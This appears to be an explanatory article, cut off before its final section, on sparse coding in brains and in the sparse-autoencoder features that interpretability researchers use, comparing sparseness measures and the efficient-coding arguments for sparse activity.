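# Neural sparseness and the assumption of few active concepts in machine representations

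## What "sparse" means for neurons and for machine features

Sparse coding is the representation of each item by strong activity in a small share of a large population of units. Neuroscientists have used the idea since the 1960s to describe how brains respond to sights, sounds and smells. More recently, interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of artificial neural networks, have relied on the related idea that a network holds a great many features, of which only a few are active on any one input. Their best-known tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), depends on this idea. They took the word "sparse" from neuroscience, but they use it to describe the activity of features, whereas neuroscientists mostly use it to describe the activity of neurons. In either field, sparseness can mean that few neurons or features respond to a given input, or that a given neuron or feature responds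 to few inputs.

### A table of stimuli and units

An experimenter might show an animal four pictures while recording from five neurons. The usual measure of a neuron's response is its firing rate, the number of electrical impulses it sends per second. The results fill a table with one row for each stimulus and one column for each unit. A unit is one neuron in a brain or, later on, one coordinate of a network's activation vector.

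| Picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 | Units active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 30 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 5 |
| Dog | 31 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 5 |
| Tree | 28 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 5 |
| Cup | 33 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 2 of 5 |
| Pictures that drive the unit | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | |

Population sparseness is the degree to which one stimulus activates only a small share of the units. Lifetime sparseness is the degree to which one unit responds to only a small share of the stimuli. Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, credit both terms to Willmore and Tolhurst. Both measures are used across the senses. *Target-dependent routing of sensory information in the olfactory system*, for instance, uses the same formula to calculate lifetime sparseness from one cell's responses to many odours and population sparseness from many cells'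 responses to one odour.

Every row in the table has two of the five units active, but the columns differ. Unit 1 responds to everything, so an experimenter who recorded only from unit 1 would find no sparseness. Unit 3 responds only to trees. If a unit counts simply as active or inactive, the row shares and the column shares must have the same average, because both come from the same eight filled cells out of twenty. Foldiak and Endres point out that the two averages need not agree when firing rates are graded.

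Columns are often narrow because each sensory neuron has a receptive field, which is the part of the sensory input, and the pattern within it, that changes the neuron's firing. A simple cell in V1, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, may respond only to an edge at one angle in one small part of the view.

In a dense code, a large share of the units respond to each input, while a local code gives each item its own unit. A hundred on-off units can represent only 100 items in a local code, but 2¹⁰⁰ in a fully dense one. A sparse code in which exactly five of the hundred units are active for each item can represent about 75 million. Foldiak and Endres describe sparse codes as a compromise because they can represent far more items than local codes and are easier for other cells to read and learn from than dense codes.

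The same kind of table can describe an artificial network. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and many vision models divide a picture into small square patches. For each token or patch, every layer computes a list of numbers called the activation vector, and each position in the list is one unit. A row therefore describes a single token or patch in its context, rather than a whole text or picture. A crowded street scene could involve hundreds of features in total while each patch involves only a handful.

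### What a sparse autoencoder computes

Trying to interpret a network by working out what each unit responds to often fails. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The hope behind SAEs is that better units of analysis exist but do not correspond to single neurons. These units are called features. A feature is a direction (or a low-dimensional region) of activation space that represents some property of the input. When people can name the property, they also call the feature a concept.

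Bricken and colleagues write an activation vector **x** as a weighted sum of feature directions,

**x** ≈ **b** + f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + f₃**d**₃ + …

where each **d** is a vector of length one, each f says how strongly that feature is active on this input, and **b** is a constant offset. The set of vectors **d** is a dictionary. Finding a dictionary such that each data point is approximately a weighted sum of a few of its vectors is dictionary learning, and a dictionary with more vectors than the data has dimensions is overcomplete.

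An SAE is a small network that does dictionary learning on another network's activations. It takes one activation vector, computes a longer list of numbers called the code, most of which are zero, and reconstructs the original vector from the code. Each entry of the code is called a latent and is paired with one dictionary vector.

A toy case with four units and eight dictionary vectors shows the steps. Four of the vectors lie along the axes, so that **e**₁ = (1, 0, 0, 0) and so on. The other four spread over all the units:

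- **h**₁ = (½, ½, ½, ½)
- **h**₂ = (½, −½, ½, −½)
- **h**₃ = (½, ½, −½, −½)
- **h**₄ = (½, −½, −½, ½)

Now let the activation be **x** = (3, 1, 3, 1). Every unit is active, but **x** is the sum of only two scaled dictionary vectors, 4**h**₁ + 2**h**₂. The encoder first multiplies **x** with each dictionary vector, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The results are 4, 2, 0 and 0 for the **h** vectors and 3, 1, 3 and 1 for the axes. The last four numbers are interference, which occurs because the axis vectors overlap with **h**₁ and **h**₂. If the encoder subtracts 3 from each of these four and then replaces every negative number with zero, the code is (4, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The decoder multiplies each dictionary vector by its entry in the code and adds up the results to get (3, 1, 3, 1).

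In a real SAE, training finds the dictionary and the amounts to subtract by minimising the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total size of the code's entries. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. Their dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 vectors, and they studied one with 4,096 most closely.

Two measures describe the resulting code, matching the two readings of the table with latents in place of neurons. L0 is the number of latents active on one input, which is 2 in the toy case; a higher L0 means a less sparse code. Latent density is the share of inputs on which a given latent is active. Neither measure alone shows that the latents match anything the network uses, because the training penalty reduces activity whether or not the network's own features are sparse. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao,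 2026) therefore treats each SAE latent as a candidate feature. Researchers still have to check that the inputs that activate it have something in common and that editing it changes the network's behaviour as expected.

### The usual assumption and its descent

The assumption under examination generally goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis, although authors differ in how much they pack into that name. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, define it by three conditions on an activation vector of dimension d and a dictionary of c unit-length vectors:

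1. The dictionary is heavily overcomplete: c is much larger than d.
2. Its vectors are nearly orthogonal: the overlap between any two of them, measured by the same multiply-and-add as in the toy case, is no larger than some small number ε.
3. The code is sparse: at most k of its entries differ from zero, and k is much smaller than c.

The second condition includes the word "nearly" because a d-dimensional space can hold only d exactly orthogonal directions. A network that stores more than d features has to give some of them overlapping directions, an arrangement known as superposition, and the overlap causes interference. The eight vectors of the toy dictionary would be a poor example of near-orthogonality because some of them overlap by ½.

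The third condition is looser than it may sound because it compares k with the size of the dictionary, not with the number of units. With the largest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained, a code with 512 active latents would use only 0.4 percent of the dictionary, but it would describe an activation with as many numbers as the layer has neurons. "Few" can mean few out of all possible features or few enough to make a short description, and a code can meet the first standard without meeting the second.

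Sparseness is partly a hypothesis about networks and partly a condition that the method for recovering features needs in order to work. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) argue in *From superposition to sparse codes* that any image contains only a small subset of all possible objects, so the variables behind it are probably sparse. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) note in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that superposition brings no benefit unless features are rarely active, because interference would otherwise cancel the gain. The method needs sparseness because recovering 4,096 coefficients from 512 numbers is possible only if most of the coefficients are zero.

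The idea goes back to the physiologist Horace Barlow, who proposed in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages* (1961) that sensory pathways recode their input to save impulses while losing little information. He speculated that at the highest level very few neurons, perhaps a single one, might be active at any instant. In *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), he made it a "dogma" that the sensory system represents the stimulus as completely as possible with the minimum number of active neurons. Olshausen and Field used sparseness as a learning rule in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996). Their program learned 192 patterns for rebuilding 16×16-pixel patches of natural scenes while keeping most coefficients near zero, and the patterns resembled the receptive fields of simple cells in V1. Others then applied sparse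 coding to word vectors. Klindt and colleagues describe a 2015 test by Faruqui and co-workers in which people had to spot the word that did not belong in a group. They succeeded 57 percent of the time when the groups came from the raw vectors and 71 percent when they came from the sparse ones. In 2023, Cunningham et al. and Bricken et al. trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the internal activations of language models.

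An SAE uses nearly the same mathematics as Olshausen and Field's sparse coding, but neurons have a different role in it. In Olshausen and Field's work, the data were pixels and the sparse coefficients modeled neurons. In an SAE, the data are the activations of artificial neurons, which need not be sparse, and the sparse coefficients stand for features.

### Three claims that run together

Because of that move, three statements that sound alike can differ in truth:

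- *Few neurons are active.* This concerns the rows of a table whose columns are neurons.
- *Few features are active.* This concerns the rows of a table whose columns are features.
- *Each feature is rarely active.* This concerns the columns of the table of features.

The toy case shows that the first two can differ. The activation (3, 1, 3, 1) uses every unit but only two features. The reverse is also possible. If a network's features were just the four **h** vectors, the activation (2, 0, 0, 0), in which a single unit is active, would equal **h**₁ + **h**₂ + **h**₃ + **h**₄, so all four features would be present. Forcing neurons to be sparse also does not make each one respond to a single feature. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and found that single neurons still responded to several unrelated things.

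The second and third claims are more closely related, because the average L0 equals the sum of all the latent densities. If 4,096 latents are each active on 1 percent of inputs, the average input activates about 41 of them. But rare latents do not guarantee that every code is sparse. If all 4,096 were active on the same 1 percent of inputs, each would still be rare, but those inputs would have completely dense codes. Conversely, a sparse code can contain features that are not rare, since a handful of latents could be active on every input without raising L0 much. Published models do not always distinguish rare features from sparse codes. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) assumes that each feature occurs in a small fraction of the data, and infers that each activation vector is a sum of only a small subset of the features. This is true of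 the average vector, but extending it to every vector requires a further assumption, such as that features occur more or less independently of one another.

Evidence usually bears directly on only one claim at a time. An electrode recording in visual cortex can show that a neuron fires for few pictures, which describes one column of the neuron table. A low L0 for an SAE on a language model means that few features are active per input on average, which describes the rows of a table that the SAE helped to construct. How far either result supports the other claims depends on how features relate to neurons and on which features tend to occur together.

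## How sparseness is measured, and how its two forms come apart

To test a claim such as "few neurons are active", researchers measure how unevenly activity is distributed across a list of responses. The list can contain the responses of many units to one stimulus (population sparseness) or of one unit to many stimuli (lifetime sparseness). Using the same formula for both is convenient, but it has also caused a good deal of confusion, because high population sparseness does not guarantee high lifetime sparseness.

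### Scoring a list of responses

Suppose the list holds n responses, r₁ to rₙ. One common score is the Treves–Rolls ratio:

a = (mean of r)² / (mean of r²)

Rolls and Treves (2011), in *The neuronal encoding of information in the brain*, apply the measure a, the squared mean response divided by the mean squared response, both to one neuron's responses across stimuli and to many neurons' responses to one stimulus. When all n responses are equal, a is 1. When only one differs from zero, a is 1/n, the lowest value possible for non-negative responses. If units are either on (1) or off (0), a is the share that are on, p, because the mean and the mean square both equal p, and p²/p = p. Rolls and Treves call a the "sparseness" of a code, although a higher value means a less sparse code.

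For graded responses, a is 0.75 if firing rates are spread evenly between zero and a maximum. It is 0.67 if the probability of a rate falls in a straight line from its highest value at zero to nothing at the maximum, and 0.5 if rates follow an exponential distribution, with many low rates and a long tail of high ones. In general, a = 1/(1 + v²), where v is the standard deviation of the responses divided by their mean. Multiplying every response by the same positive number therefore leaves a unchanged, while adding the same positive number to every response moves a towards 1.

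In 2000 Vinje and Gallant turned the scale round, so that higher values mean a sparser code, and stretched it to run from 0 to 1:

S = (1 − a) / (1 − 1/n)

The divisor matters most for short lists. Without it, the highest possible score would be 0.75 for four units but 0.996 for 256. Willmore, Bulstrode and Tolhurst (2012), in *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development*, omit the divisor, which makes little difference with their 256 model neurons. Some papers loosely describe S as a proportion of units. *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning*, for example, describes population sparseness as the proportion of model units active for a stimulus. If units are either on or off, S depends only on this proportion and falls as it rises, but if responses are graded, S has no fixed relation to it.

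Kurtosis takes a different approach. It measures how much of the variation in a list comes from rare, extreme values:

K = mean of (r − r̄)⁴ / (mean of (r − r̄)²)² − 3

Here r̄ is the mean response, and subtracting 3 gives the normal (bell-shaped) distribution a score of zero. Theorists adopted kurtosis because their model neurons often produce both positive and negative responses, centred on zero. Experimenters also use it for real firing rates, but these cannot fall below zero, and Foldiak and Endres doubt that kurtosis is a sensible measure for them.

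The most literal measure of sparseness is the share of units that are active or inactive, where a unit is active if it exceeds a chosen threshold. Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013), in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, call the inactive share "activity sparseness" and compare it to L0, which counts nonzero entries. A threshold of zero works well for an SAE, whose encoder sets most latents to exactly zero, but a neuron that fires one stray impulse would count as active.

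The scores can disagree badly. The table below gives their values for five made-up populations. The first four have 100 neurons each, and the fifth has a very large number.

| Firing rates | a | S | K | Share above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron at 100, the rest silent | 0.01 | 1.00 | 95 | 1% |
| One neuron at 100, the rest at 10 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 95 | 100% |
| One neuron silent, the rest at 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 95 | 99% |
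| Half at 100, half silent | 0.50 | 0.51 | −2 | 50% |
| Exponential distribution | 0.50 | 0.50 | 6 | 100% |

Kurtosis is the same for the first three populations, although the first is as sparse as a code can be and the third is almost completely dense. It is high when one neuron fires at a higher or lower rate than the others, regardless of the rate at which the others fire. The Treves–Rolls ratio and S separate those three populations but not the last two. Half the neurons fire equally in one of these, and all of them fire at very different rates in the other. Counting active neurons separates the last two but doesn't measure how strongly each neuron fires. If one neuron fires 50 impulses and nine others fire one each, all ten count as active at a threshold of zero, while S is 0.96.

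These measures are all valid because "few units are active" and "a few units carry most of the activity" are different properties. In a code with many weak responses, a few units can carry most of the activity even though many are active. Similarly, two SAE codes that each have an L0 of 50 may differ greatly in how many latents account for most of the reconstruction.

### Three codes with the same amount of activity

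The sparseness of rows and columns can also differ when everyone uses the same formula. Each code below has four stimuli, four on-off units and four active entries out of sixteen. Each group of digits lists the responses of units 1 to 4.

| Stimulus | Code A | Code B | Code C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 1 |
| 2 | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 3 | 0 0 1 0 | 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
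| 4 | 0 0 0 1 | 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| Population S | 1 for every stimulus | 1 for every stimulus | 0 for stimulus 1, undefined for the rest |
| Lifetime S | 1 for every unit | 0 for unit 1, undefined for the rest | 1 for every unit |

In code A, each stimulus drives its own unit. Every row and every column contains a single 1, so a is 1/4 and S is (1 − 1/4)/(1 − 1/4) = 1 for each.

In code B, unit 1 responds to everything and units 2 to 4 never respond. Each row still contains a single 1, so population S is 1 for every row. Unit 1's column is all ones, so its a is 1 and its lifetime S is 0. For units 2 to 4, the mean response and the mean squared response are both zero, so a is 0/0, which is undefined.

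Code C swaps the roles of units and stimuli in code B. Stimulus 1 drives all four units, and the other stimuli drive none. Each unit is therefore as selective as possible, but the population's response to stimulus 1 is completely dense.

No lifetime measure can stand in for a population measure. Code C has the same columns as code A except for the order of the entries within them. A lifetime measure scores each column separately and ignores the order of the stimuli, so it must give A and C the same score. Codes A and B likewise have the same rows except for the order of the entries, so no population measure can tell them apart. To distinguish A from B, an experimenter has to check whether different stimuli activate different units. The pseudosparseness index does this by averaging the correlations between a population's responses to different stimuli, and it equals 1 for code B.

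Willmore, Bulstrode and Tolhurst found a less artificial version of code C when they trained 256 model neurons on photographs with the Bienenstock–Cooper–Munro rule. Under this rule, each neuron adjusts its own connections according to how far its activity is above or below a moving threshold. In the standard form of the rule, no neuron affects any other. Individual neurons developed sparse responses, but most came to respond to much the same features, with striped receptive fields oriented in the same direction. Measuring lifetime sparseness alone would not have revealed this overlap. When the researchers added contrast normalisation, which divides each neuron's response by a measure of the whole network's activity, the neurons developed a wider range of orientations.

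### Why the averages of active shares must agree

All three codes have four active entries out of sixteen, so on average a stimulus activates a quarter of the units and a unit responds to a quarter of the stimuli. Suppose a table for K stimuli and N on-off units has T active entries.

- Stimulus k activates Tₖ units, which is a share Tₖ/N. Adding up these shares for all the stimuli gives T/N, and dividing by K gives an average of T/(KN).
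- Unit i responds to Uᵢ stimuli, which is a share Uᵢ/K. Adding up these shares for all the units gives T/K, and dividing by N gives an average of T/(KN).

The average share of units active per stimulus therefore equals the average share of stimuli active per unit. In *Sparse coding in the primate cortex* (2002), Földiák states the rule that sparseness averaged across stimuli must equal narrowness of tuning averaged across units. This holds without any assumption about independence or the type of stimulus, because both averages come from counting the same active responses, either stimulus by stimulus or unit by unit.

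The share of units that each stimulus activates and the share of stimuli that each unit responds to have the same average, but they can vary around it differently. In code A, every stimulus activates a quarter of the units, and every unit responds to a quarter of the stimuli. In code B, every stimulus still activates a quarter of the units, but one unit responds to all the stimuli and the other three respond to none. In code C, every unit responds to a quarter of the stimuli, but one stimulus activates all the units and the other three activate none.

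By the same count, an SAE's mean L0 equals the sum of its latent densities, since both equal T/K when latents are the units and inputs are the stimuli. L0 can vary widely between inputs even when its mean is 41, since half the inputs could activate one latent each and the other half 81 each. Some SAEs fix L0 at the same value for every input, but their latent densities can still differ.

The rule holds for active shares but not for every index built on them. In code B, the average population S is 1. The average lifetime S is 0 if an experimenter drops the three silent units, and 0.75 if the experimenter counts them as perfectly selective, with S = 1. The lifetime and population averages agree only if each silent unit scores 4/3, which is what the formula gives for an active share of zero but is above the top of the scale.

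With graded responses, average lifetime sparseness and average population sparseness can differ even when no unit is silent. Suppose one neuron fires at 9 impulses per second whatever the stimulus, and another always fires at 1. Neither neuron is selective, so lifetime S is 0 for both. But the responses to every stimulus are 9 and 1, which gives a = 25/41 and a population S of 0.78. Foldiak and Endres explain that the averages are guaranteed to agree only if the measure is linear, and the ratio of the squared mean to the mean square is not linear.

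They add that the averages will also agree if the units are statistically independent, but the two constant neurons show that this needs a further condition. Responses that never change are trivially independent, yet the two averages in that example are 0 and 0.78. Independent units do give similar row and column scores if their responses also have similar means and spreads, because any row is then much like a random sample from any column.

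Rolls and Treves report a case of this kind from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing where many neurons respond to objects and faces. For 29 neurons and 20 pictures, the average of a was 0.77 both per neuron and per picture. The neurons' response profiles were nearly uncorrelated, with a mean correlation of 0.049 over the 406 possible pairs. But the experimenters had scaled every neuron to the same average rate before calculating the per-picture values, which removed one way the two averages could have differed.

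### Testing the two forms on model codes

By the end of the 1990s, many researchers used lifetime kurtosis as evidence that a code was sparse in general, since they could measure it from one neuron at a time. In 2001, Willmore and Tolhurst tested whether that inference was sound by computing both forms of sparseness for several biologically inspired models of image encoding. With models, they could measure the response of every unit to every image, which no electrode recording allows.

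The codes included Gabor-like filters, which respond to a small patch of stripes at one angle and resemble the receptive fields of simple cells in V1. Another code used principal components, a set of patterns chosen so that the first accounts for as much of the variation among images as possible and each later one accounts for as much as possible of what remains.

Willmore and Tolhurst measured population sparseness with kurtosis, the Treves–Rolls ratio and activity sparseness, and the three measures agreed closely. This is reassuring for realistic codes, because the made-up populations in the first table show that the measures can disagree. Lifetime kurtosis, however, did not correlate with population sparseness across the codes. The Gabor-like filters had rather low population sparseness, although people had considered them sparse because of their high lifetime kurtosis. The principal components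 had the highest population sparseness.

The principal components look sparse because a few of them carry most of the variation among images, as Willmore and colleagues note in their later paper. For nearly any picture, the same few units give the largest responses and the rest stay close to zero, so each row looks sparse for much the same reason as in code B. The researchers detect this with a measure called dispersal. They divide the standard deviation of each unit's responses across images by the largest standard deviation in the population, then add up the results. For 256 units, dispersal is 256 if they all vary equally and close to 1 if one varies far more than any other.

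The Gabor-like filters may owe some of their high lifetime kurtosis to differences in contrast between image patches. A patch of clear sky barely drives any filter, while a patch of high-contrast foliage can drive many at once. Each filter then responds weakly to many patches and strongly to a few, but the strong responses of different filters tend to fall on the same patches, as in code C.

Lifetime kurtosis cannot detect either pattern. It does not depend on the order of the stimuli, so it cannot show whether different units respond strongly to the same stimuli. It also does not depend on scale, so multiplying all of one unit's responses by a hundred leaves its lifetime kurtosis unchanged, even though that unit now dominates every row.

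Scale also matters in recordings from real neurons. In *Statistics of visual responses in primate inferotemporal cortex to object stimuli* (2011), Lehky, Kiani and colleagues measured the responses of 674 monkey neurons to 806 photographs of objects. When they removed the most selective 10 percent of the neurons from the data, population sparseness hardly changed. When they instead removed the 10 percent whose responses varied over the widest range, it fell sharply. Among these neurons, at least, high population sparseness depended much more on a minority with large swings in firing rate than on how selective individual neurons were.

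Lifetime measurements still provide some evidence about populations. The average share of stimuli that activate a neuron equals the average share of neurons active per stimulus, so an experimenter who knew the first for a fair sample of neurons would also know the second. But lifetime measurements do not show how much the share of active neurons varies from one stimulus to the next, or whether a few neurons dominate.

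### What else moves the numbers

Every measure of sparseness depends on choices about recording and analysis, so two laboratories can apply the same formula to the same brain area and get different answers.

Raising the threshold for calling a unit active can only make a code look sparser. Zylberberg and DeWeese used a threshold of four impulses for model responses that each pooled eight units, and they note that a higher threshold would have raised their activity sparseness. A longer time window makes a code look less sparse. A neuron that fires at random, at an average of five impulses per second, will fire at least once in about 5 percent of 10-millisecond windows but in more than 99 percent of one-second windows, so Zylberberg and DeWeese regard lifetime sparseness as somewhat ambiguous. Sparseness in a language model similarly depends on whether researchers measure it over tokens or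 whole texts. If a latent is active on 1 percent of tokens, and each token is independent of the others, it will be active at least once in about 99 percent of 500-token texts.

Short counting windows also make weak activity hard to distinguish from silence. Lehky and colleagues counted impulses over 140 milliseconds and showed each picture about ten times. One impulse across all ten presentations is a rate of 0.7 impulses per second, so they could not distinguish a true rate of 0.4 from zero.

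Many neurons fire even when nothing is on the screen, and subtracting this spontaneous rate can change how sparse their responses appear. Rolls and Treves describe one inferior temporal neuron with a spontaneous rate of 20 impulses per second. Across 68 pictures, its value of a was 0.69 with the raw rates and 0.19 after the experimenters subtracted the spontaneous rate from each response. These values convert to 0.31 and 0.82 on the Vinje–Gallant index. Lifetime kurtosis would not have changed, because subtracting a constant does not affect the shape of a distribution. The raw rates describe what other cells receive, while the subtracted rates describe how much the picture altered the firing, so neither value of a is correct in general.

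**Differences between neurons.** The population with one neuron at 100 and ninety-nine at 10 is an example that Lehky and colleagues use as a warning. If those rates never change, the population looks sparse for every stimulus but conveys nothing about any of them. To guard against this, they divided each neuron's responses by its mean across all the pictures, which leaves lifetime scores as they were. The medians for two of their measures were:

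| Measure | Lifetime | Population, raw rates | Population, rates divided by each neuron's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurtosis | 1.88 | 9.61 | 7.98 |
| Vinje–Gallant S | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.36 |

Population sparseness exceeded lifetime sparseness on these measures and on two others. Dividing each neuron's responses by their mean removed about three-quarters of the gap for S, but only about a fifth for kurtosis. When the researchers divided by each neuron's standard deviation instead, population kurtosis fell below lifetime kurtosis. Whether this population is "sparser" than its neurons therefore depends on which differences between neurons count as part of the code. One can argue for keeping these differences because a cell that receives the signals gets the actual rates, or for removing them because a constant difference in rate carries no information about the picture.

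**Population size.** Kurtosis depends on rare extreme values, which small samples tend to miss. Sample size also limits how high it can go. By the formula above, the kurtosis of n responses is at most n²/(n − 1) − 6, which occurs when all the responses but one are equal. This maximum is 95 for 100 neurons, about 5 for ten, and below zero for four. Code A, in which every stimulus drives exactly one unit, is therefore less sparse than a bell curve by this measure.

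Sample size can have a large effect on measured kurtosis. Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno (2021), in *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates*, found an average population kurtosis of 3.0 for 66 V1 neurons recorded together while a monkey viewed natural images. The average was −0.6 for artificial populations of ten neurons, made by taking one neuron from each of ten recording sessions. When they drew random groups of ten from the larger population, the two kinds of data agreed closely, which points to sample size, rather than separate recording, as the cause of the gap. Comparisons of kurtosis between studies therefore mean little unless the numbers of neurons are similar.

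Recording neurons one at a time introduces a smaller error of its own, because it misses any tendency of neurons to fluctuate together from moment to moment. In simulations Lehky, Kiani and colleagues ran for 674 neurons, a realistic correlation of 0.05 between neurons lowered population sparseness by 1.8 percent, and one of 0.2 lowered it by 6.7 percent.

A neuron's measured selectivity depends on the stimuli used to test it. A neuron that responds to faces will seem highly selective if most of the pictures show landscapes, and much less so if they all show faces. With spontaneous firing subtracted, the neurons that Rolls and Treves discuss had an average sparseness a of 0.33 for faces and other pictures together, but 0.60 for faces alone. Földiák notes that such cells are tightly tuned in the space of all possible stimuli but may be broadly tuned within their preferred category. We would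 need to know what the animal normally sees to say how often these cells are active in ordinary life.

Lehky, Kiani and colleagues tested how much an unbalanced set of pictures could distort their measurements. When they added 100 more of each neuron's responses to its most effective pictures, average lifetime kurtosis fell from 3.50 to 2.47. Adding responses to ineffective pictures raised it slightly, to 3.65. Population kurtosis stayed between 12.1 and 12.7. The test covered only moderate shifts within a set of isolated objects on a grey background, so it does not show what would happen with cluttered natural scenes.

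Experimenters recording with an electrode find neurons by their impulses, so they miss neurons that never fire. Földiák adds that researchers have limited time and tend to move on from a cell if they cannot find anything that excites it. Both effects remove the most selective neurons from the sample and make codes look denser than they are. If 10 of 100 neurons respond to each stimulus but only 50 ever respond during the experiment, a recording of those 50 will show an active share of 20 percent instead of 10. Lehky, Kiani and colleagues accept that their method would have missed silent cells. They expect the number to be small because the distribution of selectivity in their data showed no sign of a second peak at the high end. However, neurons that never fired could not have appeared in that distribution.

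Researchers can count the latents in an SAE that never activate. These latents don't affect mean L0, but they lower the average density, so a dictionary can appear to have rarer features just because more of its latents are unused.

Another mistake is to measure population sparseness by counting the neurons that respond to at least one stimulus. *Latency shortening with enhanced sparseness and responsiveness in V1* reports that more neurons responded, and that each was more selective, during active viewing than when an image was flashed. These findings are compatible. In code A, every unit responds to at least one stimulus, even though each stimulus activates only a quarter of the units.

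## Why efficient coding predicts sparse activity, and how much of it

Efficient coding is the hypothesis that sensory systems represent their usual input with little waste. The waste can be unused signalling capacity, unnecessary energy use, or the extra neurons and time that other cells need to learn from the code. Each kind of waste leads to a different argument for sparseness. Some of these arguments predict population sparseness, some predict lifetime sparseness, and some predict only a low average firing rate.

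### Redundancy and the economy of impulses

Barlow's argument of 1961 uses Claude Shannon's information theory, in which a message carries more information the less probable it is. Redundancy is the fraction of a channel's capacity that its messages leave unused. Suppose a pathway has F nerve fibres, each of which can send at most one impulse in each of R time slots per second and on average sends I impulses per second. Barlow gives its capacity, in bits per second, as

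C = −FR [p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)], where p = I/R

Capacity is greatest when fibres fire in half of their time slots. Barlow assumed that a relay in the pathway could change only the average impulse rate, and that this rate is normally below half. In that range, a lower rate means a smaller capacity, so a relay that passes on the same information with fewer impulses leaves less capacity unused. It can do this by giving the most common inputs the outputs with the fewest impulses and keeping the outputs with more impulses for rare inputs. With two input fibres and two output fibres, for example, the most common of the four input patterns should produce no impulses and the rarest should produce two.

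This argument predicts a low mean rate but neither form of sparseness. It even implies that some stimuli should produce dense responses, because an improbable input should trigger many impulses.

Four decades later, Barlow (2001), in *Redundancy reduction revisited*, concluded that the original hypothesis had put too much weight on compression. If the limit is on the number of neurons rather than the number of impulses, removing redundancy produces a dense code in which all neurons are active about equally often. The anatomy is also evidence against compression in the cortex. The two human optic nerves contain about 2 million fibres, whereas V1 probably has about a billion neurons. V1 cannot hold more information about an image than the nerves deliver, so if its capacity is larger, it must be more redundant. Barlow still favoured keeping few neurons *active*, but for a different reason, which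 was that it makes regularities in the input easier to find.

### The price of activity

The hundred on-off units from the first section also show what a code gains and loses by using less activity. If exactly k units are active for each stimulus, the number of possible patterns is the number of ways to choose k units from 100.

| Active neurons | Possible patterns | Bits | Bits per active neuron |
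|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 5 | about 75 million | 26 | 5.2 |
| 50 | about 10²⁹ | 96 | 1.9 |

The code with fifty active neurons carries the most information, but each active neuron contributes the least. Which code is best depends on what activity costs. Suppose a silent neuron uses one unit of energy and an active one uses r units. The codes then deliver the following numbers of bits per thousand units of energy:

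| Active neurons | r = 1 | r = 10 | r = 100 | r = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 61 | 33 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 262 | 180 | 44 | 5.1 |
| 50 | 963 | 175 | 19 | 1.9 |

Fifty active neurons are best when an active neuron uses no more energy than a silent one (r = 1), five are best at r = 10 and r = 100, and one is best at r = 1,000. For a large population of independent on-off neurons, the best share of active neurons, p, solves p = (1 − p)ʳ. It falls from 50 percent at r = 1 to 16 percent at r = 10, 3.3 percent at r = 100 and 0.5 percent at r = 1,000. Levy and Baxter's *Energy Efficient Neural Codes* (1996) showed that, for both on-off and graded neurons, the codes with the greatest capacity are usually not the best once energy counts, and that the best firing rate falls as activity takes more energy.

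Adding neurons can also reduce activity, as Barlow noted in 1961. A population of 1,000 neurons needs only 13 active at a time to carry the 96 bits that 100 neurons carry with 50 active. This reduction is worthwhile only if silent neurons require few resources.

*The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) estimates how much energy neural signaling uses in the human cortex. One impulse uses about 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. After the cortex's other energy needs are met, the remaining supply would support an average of only 0.16 impulses per second per neuron. If a strong signal means ten impulses in 200 milliseconds, about 1 neuron in 312 could send one at any moment. Such a burst uses more than 100 times as much energy as keeping the neuron at rest for the same time. At that ratio, Levy and Baxter's analysis gives an optimal active share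 of about 3 percent. The energy supply could not support that share everywhere at once, so Lennie infers that the brain has to move energy between regions as tasks change.

These figures are rough. When Lennie set several uncertain quantities to values that lower the energy used per impulse, the sustainable average rose to 0.94 impulses per second. For rodents, whose impulses use about a third as much energy, Attwell and Laughlin's *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (2001) predicts that up to 15 percent of neurons are active at the same time.

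An energy budget limits the total activity in the table of stimuli and units. To conclude from a low average rate that few neurons are active, Lennie has to assume that working neurons fire in strong bursts while the rest stay silent. A population in which every neuron fired steadily at 0.16 impulses per second would use the same amount of energy. The budget also gives no reason to expect the same number of active neurons for every stimulus. Barlow's formula gives a capacity of 28.6 bits per time slot for 100 neurons that are active 5 percent of the time on average, slightly more than the 26.2 bits available when exactly five must be active every time.

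*No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex* (Berkes, White and Fiser, 2009) lists low energy use as a benefit of lifetime sparseness. But the Vinje–Gallant index it uses doesn't depend on the overall level of firing. A neuron that fires rarely but equally for every stimulus uses little energy but has a lifetime sparseness score of zero.

### Readout and memory

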